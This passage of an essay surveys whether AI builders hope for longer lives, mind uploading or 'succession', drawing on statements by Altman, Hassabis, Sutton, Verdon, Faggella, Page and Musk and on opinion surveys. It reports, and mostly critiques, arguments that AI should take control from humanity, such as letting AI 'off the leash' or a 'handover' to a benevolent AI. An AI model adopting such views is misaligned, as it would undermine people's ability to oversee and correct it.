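Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has been more open about uploading. In a 2016 New Yorker profile by Tad Friend, he called a merger between people and AI the best scenario, because he thought that otherwise one side would enslave the other. He described uploading brains to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" of the merger and said, "I'd love that." In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he argued that the merger had already begun with phones and social media, and might continue through electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, he wrote, humanity might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer, and then fade away. His main reason for merging was to avoid conflict and obsolescence, and he barely discussed ageing.

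A few months later Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review (2018) that Altman had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that planned to preserve brains for later uploading. Nectome would pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of terminally ill customers while they were alive and under anaesthetic. This would kill them, but Nectome hoped that people in the future could recover their minds from the preserved tissue. Altman told Regalado, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

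Joining Nectome's list was a stronger sign of interest than a speech, but the $10,000 deposit was refundable and a small sum for Altman. He also had a professional connection to the company as president of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. People who sign up for preservation do not always expect to wake up. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, has arranged for cryonics, but told the podcaster Bari Weiss in 2023 that he saw it more as an ideological statement than as something he expected to work.

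Altman committed far more money to slowing ageing. Regalado reported in 2023 that Altman had provided all of the $180 million that launched Retro Biosciences, a company trying to delay ageing. Altman had also put $375 million into the nuclear fusion company Helion, and said that the two investments had taken all his liquid wealth. Such a large investment in Retro is good evidence that he values longer life, even if he also hoped for a profit, but it is weaker evidence of why he runs an AI company. Retro works on cells and drugs and did not need AGI to begin. Someone confident that AGI would soon cure ageing would have less reason to fund slower biological research, except as insurance.

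The two interests have since come closer together. OpenAI built a specialised model to help Retro redesign proteins used to rejuvenate cells, and said that Altman was not directly involved. In January 2026 OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains with computers. The name matches his 2017 post, which suggests that his interest in the idea has lasted. However, connecting a living brain to a computer would not upload the person or stop the brain from ageing.

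### Hassabis, Goertzel and Kurzweil

Hassabis talks mostly about disease. In an April 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*, he said that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, and that the end of all disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Later that year he told Steven Levy of *Wired* that AGI could bring "much healthier and longer lifespans", but he listed this as one of several benefits, alongside new sources of energy.

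Hassabis's work fits these statements. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs. But curing particular diseases is a more modest aim than ending ageing, because a patient whose cancer is cured at 85 still has the heart and kidneys of an 85-year-old. Unless ageing itself counts as a disease, he could achieve much of what he promises without making anyone live to 150.

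Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI and founded the AI company SingularityNET, has been more direct, saying that he would ask an early AGI to cure ageing. Among company founders, he comes closest to treating this as one of AGI's first tasks. He has also applied narrower AI methods to genetic data from fruit flies bred for long life, and SingularityNET later launched a longevity project called Rejuve. Still, curing ageing may not be his reason for building AGI, and he is also keen on minds that go far beyond human ones.

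Kurzweil also belongs to this group, since he joined Google in 2012. In a 2024 interview with The Guardian, he said that he expected longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s and that his first plan was to stay alive until then. He was still taking about 80 pills a day. His position shows that Google was willing to employ someone with these hopes, but not that his managers shared them.

### A remark at a Silicon Valley dinner

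People who work in AI may discuss uploading more freely in private. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, by the science journalist Laura Spinney (2026), opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley at which every guest worked in AI. The host marvelled that they belonged to the last generation of humans who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their consciousnesses instead. The host's remark goes beyond what Amodei or Altman has said in public.

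The evidence is very indirect, because Spinney heard only a paraphrase of the remark from a European AI researcher who was at the table. The host and the researcher are anonymous, and the dinner took place some months before the article appeared in The Guardian in May 2026. The host may also have exaggerated to entertain the guests, and their politeness would not mean that they agreed. Teslo's conversation with a man who builds AI in San Francisco was closer to first-hand, since he was speaking to her. Spinney's story makes it credible that some people in the industry talk this way among themselves, but we can't tell from it how many do.

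### What the companies say they are for

The leading companies do not name longer life as a founding purpose, and the statements of purpose described here do not mention ageing or uploading. DeepMind set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement promised to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and its 2018 charter applied the same aim to AGI. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Elon Musk's xAI said it wanted to understand the universe.

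Missions this broad could cover almost any benefit, and a founder with unusual private hopes would have good reason to leave them out of a document meant to attract staff and investors. Still, people in the industry who wanted to work on ageing said so elsewhere. In 2013, Google created a separate company, Calico, to study ageing and the diseases that come with it. Retro, which was started with Altman's money, had the more specific goal of adding ten years to healthy human life.

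## What advocates of succession say

Advocates of succession have a harder case to make than company leaders who promise longer lives. Listeners could enjoy a longer life, but many of them might have no place in the future that advocates of succession describe. Three of the best-known advocates, Richard Sutton, Guillaume Verdon and Daniel Faggella, start from quite different ideas and disagree about how selective humanity should be about what succeeds it.

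### Sutton and AI as offspring

Sutton forecasts that succession is inevitable, and he also gives reasons for welcoming it. In his conversation with Patel, he took what he called the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, and people can create new intelligent beings by having children without understanding how intelligence works. In Sutton's view, AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent beings can understand intelligence, alter it quickly and design their successors. He counts this as one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud of it. His account fits today's AI badly, since engineers train large neural networks without knowing in detail how they work.

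Sutton also compared AIs to children in an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, which Landymore summarises in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button for switching off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He said that most species go extinct eventually, and that if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He did not say that humanity is holding the universe back, or that he wants AIs to kill anyone.

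The comparison with children leaves out how societies deal with dangerous adults. Parents can't switch off a child, but police and courts can restrain a grown child who turns violent, because together they are far stronger than any one offender. Nobody could count on restraining a hostile superintelligence that way.

Patel objected that Nazis were human too, so regarding AIs as kin would not make it safe to give them power. He wanted developers to instil good values in AIs, as parents try to do with children. Sutton questioned whether there are universal values to instil, and warned against feeling entitled to a good future because humans were here first. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. But he said that people should seek to make any change voluntary, and called this very important. That seems hard to achieve if, as he forecasts,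 resources and power eventually go to the most intelligent beings, because people who declined to take part would still have to live in a world that those beings ran.

In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) compared the politics of AI with the politics of people. He opposed centralised control based on fear in both, and preferred "decentralized cooperation", which BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also suggested that it might be fitting to regard some AIs more as citizens than as tools, and said that treating powerful ones as mere slaves would be unethical. He did not extend this view to systems such as self-driving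 vehicles.

Sutton's forecast starts from the premise that no single authority speaks for humanity. His argument would fail if a world government could halt the development of superintelligence, but given these political views, he would presumably oppose creating one.

### Verdon and the will of the universe

Verdon, a physicist, bases his case on thermodynamics. In July 2022, writing as Beff Jezos, he and another pseudonymous writer published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a founding text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They presented it as a physics-first view of the movement's principles.

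The text relies on the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation. England proposed that when an outside source keeps driving energy through a collection of matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that absorb and release that energy better than others. Beff describes life as a product of this process, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its environment and so preserve and replicate its form. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that the movement takes this to be a general principle that favours ever more complex and intelligent life, including "super-organisms" such as countries and markets. Verdon asks his followers to have faith in the process, accelerate it and follow the "will of the universe", which in practice means developing advanced AI as fast as possible.

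Humans have no special role in this reasoning. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes the movement's statement that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material a mind runs on. The same passage contrasts e/acc with transhumanism and identifies Verdon as a post-humanist. The statement alone does not amount to a call for human extinction, because someone could be indifferent to what minds run on and still object to killing existing ones. Samuel nevertheless interprets e/acc in a Vox article as favouring rapid AI development even at the expense of humanity.

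Dissipative adaptation is a theory about how matter tends to behave. Even if physicists confirmed it completely, it would not follow that people ought to promote that tendency. Doctors try to stop tumours, for example, although tumours also draw energy from their surroundings and make more of themselves.

Verdon also has to consider that the most successful machines might have no experiences. A reader commenting on the text by Beff quotes its answer that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. The reader replies that an idea can fit into a philosophy without being true. The reply is fair, because nobody has shown that consciousness makes a machine more competitive, and it might use up resources without helping. If so, the competition that Verdon trusts could produce Alexander's paperclip-making machine as easily as his galaxy of artists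 and philosophers.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella, an AI market researcher, says a successor would have to be so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. He calls such a posthuman intelligence a "worthy successor". On the podcast *The Trajectory*, he asks technology, policy and research leaders what should come after humans and how to create a worthy successor.

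In his essays, Faggella emphasises two traits in a successor. It must be conscious, since otherwise its achievements would be good for nobody. It must also have autopoiesis, a term from biology for self-creation, which he uses to mean the ability to keep developing new powers and to discover forms of value that people cannot imagine. A conscious successor without this ability might do little more with the universe than humans have done.

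Anyone who takes these conditions seriously has a reason to go slowly. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so a developer who launched a superintelligence now could not tell whether it qualified. The second trait adds another problem, because a mind that keeps remaking itself might be worthy when it takes over but later lose its consciousness or good character. Unlike Verdon's followers, Faggella's cannot leave such questions to evolution.

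### The New York symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel could attend only if she quoted no one by name except the keynote speakers. Her article does not give the number or seniority of the company employees.

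Faggella told the audience that people could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked why people should not let AI spread the flame much further, and experience bliss and create value beyond anything humans have dreamed of, if it could. The audience applauded loudly.

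Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, dissented. He wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that this was still possible. Faggella called him brave and said he was in probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If AI can remain a tool, then succession is a choice, contrary to the claim that it is inevitable, and those who favour it have to persuade everyone else.

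Afterwards, a couple of dozen guests went to a nearby hotel balcony for drinks. Samuel talked with a biologist who wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans. He said people should then take it "off the leash" and let it control both its own evolution and humanity's. He expected only a select group of people to make it through the change. Samuel also met the AI company researcher who could accept the loss of every human. Both men could accept the end of ordinary humanity, but the biologist wanted some people to become part of what came next. Some other guests did not call themselves successionists.

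### Page, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

The best-known argument about succession took place a decade or more ago between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at a birthday party for Musk in California's Napa Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). As Landymore recounts, Tegmark recalled Page arguing that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". According to the essay excerpt on Slashdot, Page thought that people would be wrong to restrain digital minds and should let the best minds win. Tegmark also wrote that Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some minds as inferior merely because they ran on silicon.

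Musk told the story again in a podcast interview for the magazine Tablet, which appeared in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they often discussed the future of AI. At the party, Musk argued that humans must still exist in the future and that machine consciousness alone would not be enough. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which side Page was on. Musk described this as the last straw. He said Google had most of the world's best AI researchers, computing power and money, and Page did not seem to care whether humanity survived. Musk therefore decided to found OpenAI as Google's opposite, an open-source nonprofit.

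Tegmark's book supports Musk's account of what Page said, but Tegmark was not a neutral witness, since Musk had given $10 million to the AI safety institute Tegmark helped found. Page has not published his own version. Musk also has an interest in how people remember OpenAI's origins, because he later sued the company for departing from its original structure.

Accounts differ on when the argument happened. Landymore and Samuel date it to 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The excerpt on Slashdot gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. The date affects how much the dispute could have contributed to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. If Isaacson is right, the argument came before Google bought DeepMind and about two and a half years before OpenAI existed. If the party was in the summer of 2015, Sam Altman had already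 emailed Musk in May to suggest that someone other than Google should develop AI first, so the quarrel may have strengthened Musk's resolve but did not start the discussion.

Musk had other reasons for concern. In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis traces his alarm to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would allow humanity to survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity could follow people there, which Musk had not considered.

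### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk's statements about succession have changed. On 3 August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was increasingly probable. Altman used the same comparison in 2017. As Arena Magazine points out, a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up, so the comparison leaves open whether humans die out or merely stop mattering.

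On 2 April 2025 Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He had become more confident in the forecast and no longer said he hoped it was wrong. In July 2026 he told The Economist that humans would not be in charge of the world in ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*).

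In an October 2026 post quoted by Teslo, Musk went beyond forecasting and called superintelligence spreading to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Later that month he spoke to Isaacson, in an interview that also appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He said that AI might still threaten human survival, but that no individual could stop the race, so he preferred to take part and try to influence it. He did not think humans could keep final control over minds a million times more capable than their own. He compared humanity's likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people observe but don't try to rule. As a safeguard, he proposed making AI seek the truth and be curious about everything, so that it would find human civilisation interesting and value it. Curiosity might not protect humans well, because scientists also dissect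 and experiment on animals that interest them.

In the Tablet interview, published on 1 December 2026, the host asked whether humanity's role as a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but said that humans should not step aside. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为"黑猩猩部落"* (2026), his reason was engineering rather than sentiment. He argued that humans should remain as a safety net because they have proved that they can survive on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital superintelligence will be.

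Commentators had already drawn different conclusions from the earlier posts. Teslo thinks that Musk, who first took an interest in AI to fight Page's successionism, now seems to have made peace with the possibility. Davis read the 2025 post as coming from someone who had given up after more than a decade of trying but also felt awe at a cosmic process. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented the October post as a new version of an old warning, and Musk as still concerned about safety. The post might also be conditional, meaning that if humans turn out to be a bootloader, this would be the best result they could hope for.

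The December interview makes it unlikely that Musk wants humans to disappear. However, if he values people only as a safety net, he would have less reason to keep them once digital minds proved reliable. The two Chinese accounts also differ on what he says his companies aim to do. In 虎嗅网's translation, they aim to expand the future of human consciousness, but in 凤凰网's summary they aim to expand consciousness, which machines might do without people.

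Musk's preferred future is clearer evidence of what he values. He told Tablet's interviewer that he most liked the future in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where humans are not in charge but superintelligent AIs protect them and help them flourish. It seems that Musk still wants humanity to survive but no longer expects it to remain in control.

### Handover to an aligned AI

In San Francisco, some people use "handover" for a future in which humans cede control to a benevolent AI and live on under its care. This counts as succession, but its purpose differs from Page's or Faggella's. The AI would govern for people's benefit, so a handover that ended in human extinction would be a failure, though a successionist might consider it a success if the AI were a worthy successor.

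Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover. She also discusses an essay by Scott Alexander that compares several versions of a handover. Alexander appears to favour one in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. This plan depends on checking the AI correctly, because people could not take back control if they made a mistake. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean under its rule, and how most of humanity could be said to have consented.

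Teslo published her report in November 2026, only three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Successionism did not seem common to her in the circles she had met by then, although she had overheard people say that all humans could disappear if something better took their place. Most people in those circles wanted humanity to survive, but many of them regarded handover as one of the better outcomes.

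The AI developer who spoke to Teslo said that disempowerment was not his preferred outcome but was much better than what he feared most, "that we might all die". He accepted the loss of human control because he thought the likely alternative was worse. Someone with his priorities would have reason to change course if a safe way to keep humans in charge appeared. Faggella would not, because he thinks a worthy AI should be in charge even if humans could safely keep control.

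### Influence inside AI companies

Estimates of successionists' influence vary. Samuel, writing for Vox, calls succession "not a fringe view" and says it is becoming highly influential. Price called it a niche position with some influential believers, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers regularly discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. Lanier had heard researchers complain that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He thought that few people held successionist beliefs, but that they were "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier does not name them in the published excerpts, so the claim is hard to check.

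Sutton has the greatest scientific reputation of the advocates who have spoken openly, and he received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. But as Landymore notes, he does not make the decisions at a big technology company. Page did, as head of Google when it bought DeepMind and then of its parent company until 2019. He is the clearest example of someone with reported successionist views who had power over a leading AI laboratory. But his remarks at a party do not show that those views guided Google's research, and Google had obvious commercial reasons to invest in AI.

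Verdon has attracted prominent supporters in the technology industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", alongside Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. Garry Tan, who now runs Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely efficient computers. Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which is a boast about speed and possibly a joke. Andreessen and Tan evidently like the call for faster technological progress, from which investors can also profit, but they may not share Verdon's indifference to whether the future is biological.

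Attendance at the New York symposium is even weaker evidence of agreement. Carson argued against the organiser, and Samuel was there to report on the event. Employees of AI companies might have gone because they were curious, wanted to meet people in the field or hoped to challenge the idea, and none of them had to state a position publicly. Faggella thought most of the room disagreed with Carson, but he had organised the event, and Samuel does not report a vote. The researcher on the balcony did express a successionist view, but he spoke for himself. Showing that such views affect what a company builds would require evidence about its decisions, such as managers rejecting a safeguard because they wanted AI to succeed humanity. None of these reports describes such a decision.

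## Surveys of researchers and the public

No published survey appears to show how many of the people building advanced AI hope to live for centuries, upload their minds or hand the world over to machines. Pollsters have surveyed AI researchers many times since 2016, but mostly about when AI will reach various levels of ability and how badly things could go. Polls of the public address the three hopes more directly, especially the hope for a longer life, but the public does not decide what AI companies build.

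### AI researchers and company staff

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent then assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance.

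The answer scale used human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so a successionist who would accept extinction if worthy machines took over had no obvious way to answer. Some might have followed the example and rated that future as bad, while others might have rated it as good. The results therefore can't be used to distinguish researchers who hope for succession from those who expect AI to serve people well. In further questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but these questions covered only how likely the outcome was, not whether it would be bad.

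Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 39% chose faster progress, 35% chose slower progress and 27% chose the current speed. People who hope AI will arrive in time to slow their own ageing would presumably choose faster progress, but so would people who want better products or a richer economy.

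In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts more directly when they wanted AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This is roughly the artificial researcher that Amodei expects to speed up medicine. Of the experts who answered, 23% wanted developers to build more powerful and general systems as fast as possible, 28% wanted AGI soon but not that fast, 42% preferred "eventually, but not soon", and 7% said never. Only 111 of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and only 18 worked in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion inside AI companies. The question also did not cover respondents' reasons.

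In the same survey, 57% agreed that some current or future AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings with moral status. The safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics and industry staff, but most of them did not want AGI soon. In this small group, at least, thinking that AIs could matter morally was not associated with wanting to build them quickly.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports the views of 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults, is more relevant to succession, since an AI successor without any experiences might have no moral status. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. Both groups were divided on whether developers should create such systems. However, someone could want to build a conscious AI as a scientific experiment or a companion without wanting it to inherit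 the world.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for forecasts. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with about 11% who named malicious use and 7% who named jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that most researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. If so, most probably don't expect it to make anyone immortal. But the question allowed only one main worry, so a respondent who named misuse might also have feared extinction.

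O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. Unusual hopes could be rare in this broad group but common at a few AI companies. People with strong opinions about AI may also be more likely to answer such a survey, or less likely if they expect disapproval.

Anthropic's survey of its own employees, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of respondents expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the responding staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전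 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

These answers suggest that people at Anthropic hold beliefs about AI that would make an early cure for ageing seem possible. Someone who thinks AI could soon make Nobel-worthy discoveries has more reason than most to hope it will extend their life. But the main findings are about capabilities, productivity and unemployment, so they do not show that staff hold this hope or that it keeps them at the company. An employee could also expect such discoveries and fear them.

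### How many people accept replacement

People discussing successionism online sometimes say that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement. The figure probably comes from a 2023 post on X by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. He recalled that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% had argued that it would be good.

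Critch was relying on memory, and the people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher may differ from their colleagues. Some may also have defended the position for the sake of argument. His recollection is decent evidence that more people hold the view than the few who defend it in public, but it doesn't establish how common the view is among AI developers. Price called the view niche and Samuel said it was not fringe, but neither gave a count of the people who hold it.

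The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi about a similar encounter. A man she met at a conference workshop said that while everyone else worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun did not think this belief was common in AI laboratories, but she thought it made progress on policy and safety much harder.

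*Why They Disagree* used language models to analyse interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If many prominent people in the debate were successionists, disagreements about values would presumably come up more often. However, speakers left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, and a guest who welcomed extinction might not want to say so to a large audience.

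Even an accurate count of people who accept humanity's replacement by machines would not show how many work towards it. A programmer might think machines would be good successors but have joined an AI company for the salary. A colleague who finds the idea horrifying might help build the same system because she expects a less careful company to build it if hers doesn't. To distinguish their motives, researchers would have to ask what would make each of them stop.

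### Living much longer

The best-known American poll on radical life extension dates from spring 2013, when the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 US adults about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. 38% said they would want the treatments themselves and 56% said they would not, although about two-thirds thought that most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Slightly more than half thought such treatments would be bad for society.

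In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) found more interest in living longer. When they asked about 1,000 people to assume guaranteed good health, a large majority wanted to live to at least 120. The guarantee probably explains much of the difference, since people asked only about reaching 120 may imagine decades of frailty. One of the researchers, Joe Betts-LaCroix, was not disinterested. He went on to run Retro Biosciences, the longevity company that Altman funded.

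Both surveys asked people to imagine a treatment that does not exist. Saying yes committed them to nothing, and someone who says no at 40 might change her mind at 85 if a doctor offered it. Cryonics is the closest real choice, and only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. That number also reflects its price and widespread doubt that it works, so it doesn't measure how many people would take a proven drug.

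People are clearer about wanting cures. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, for Anthropic's first *Public Record* survey (Anthropic, 2026). Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, chosen by 48%, and helping people with disabilities came second, chosen by 36%. Curing disease is close to what Hassabis promises, but it is a much more modest goal than a lifespan of 150. Many of the people who chose it may only want to reach 85 in good health.

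Americans also don't seem to think these benefits justify haste. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll, published in September 2026, in which they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but wanted to slow its development without stopping it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. Amodei's promise of cures is therefore popular, but Americans may not share his wish to deliver them as fast as possible.

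A larger survey would not necessarily be more representative. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. The participants came from 159 countries, but all of them used Claude and had chosen to take part, so the sample excluded people who avoid AI because they dislike where it is heading.

### Superintelligence and human extinction

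Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Americans were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. The 73% includes those who were only somewhat concerned, and not all of them necessarily want to stop the technology. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

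YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about human extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The change among liberals suggests that these opinions are not yet settled, so a poll from 2023 may already be a poor guide to what people think now.

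Other surveys have asked whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, 64% said developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. That figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute campaigns for a halt. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, an independent academic study by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, also found majority support for restrictions. In 2023, 63% of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. Faggella wants a conscious machine as a successor, so his proposal would probably be very unpopular.

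*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined whether people think extinction would be especially terrible, which is a separate question from whether they oppose a risky technology. Its experiments involved 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The experimenters then asked which step was the greater loss, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to extinction.

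The second step could easily be much worse on the impersonal view, because it also removes everyone who would have lived later. But in one American sample, only about 23% of those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order chose the second step as worse. Most people seem to have focused on the deaths themselves, and the first step involves four times as many as the second. When the experimenters replaced killing with sterilisation, so that nobody died in the catastrophe, the share choosing the second step rose to about 47%.

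The quality of the future made an even bigger difference. Another group read that humanity, if it avoided extinction, would live on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. About 77% of them thought the second step was the greater loss. People can evidently care a great deal about future lives once someone describes them, but they don't usually think of them unprompted.

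The experiment gives successionists only limited support. They also ask people to value a very good future, but the future described in the experiment was one that humans would enjoy. Participants were not asked whether a galaxy full of happy machines would make up for the loss of humanity. Even those who did not consider extinction uniquely bad had ranked it as the worst of the three outcomes.

### Approval of uploading

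There is far less polling on uploading, and many people have never thought about it before a researcher asks. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues therefore used a story in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018). Across four studies, a total of 952 participants read about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, then judged whether this was morally acceptable.

Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval of uploading. People who were more anxious about death also approved more, as one would expect if they saw uploading as an escape from it. People who valued purity highly, or who felt more disgust about sex, were more likely to condemn the scientist. This suggests that people react to uploading partly because it feels unnatural or contaminating, and not just because of its practical risks.

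*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021), a later study of about a thousand people, found that those with a more Machiavellian personality, meaning a greater readiness to manipulate others for their own benefit, were more likely to approve of mind uploading. This is a correlation across the whole sample, and many participants who approved would have had low scores for Machiavellianism, so it does not show that people who want to be uploaded are manipulative. Participants were also judging the technology in a story, not deciding whether to use it themselves.

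The finding about science fiction may matter more for AI companies. Fiction shaped the early hopes of Yudkowsky and Moravec. If AI researchers read more science fiction than most people, they may be more comfortable with uploading, and the public's reaction would be a poor guide to theirs. Laakasuo's experiments did not test whether this is true of AI researchers.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on whether uploading could work. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between its cells. They did not agree on which details of those connections a copy would need to reproduce. The median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

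The figure of 40% is surprisingly high for an idea that many people know only from fiction. It is only an informed guess, because no one has emulated a mammal's brain in this way, and the neuroscientists' answers varied widely. Those who chose to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book advocating brain preservation, although the respondents did not necessarily share his enthusiasm.

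The same neuroscientists estimated when emulation would become possible, with median dates of about 2045 for a tiny worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. A person who was 40 when the survey came out would be 140 in 2125, so she could hope to be uploaded only if AI brought the date forward, medicine greatly lengthened her life or someone preserved her brain in the meantime.

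## Experiments on ageing and on copying brains

AI could bring forward a treatment for ageing or the first human upload only by easing whatever now slows the research. It could relieve the shortage of good ideas and of people to analyse data, but the other constraints are physical. Researchers have to wait years to learn whether a drug keeps people alive, and they have to cut a brain into extremely thin slices before they can trace its wiring.

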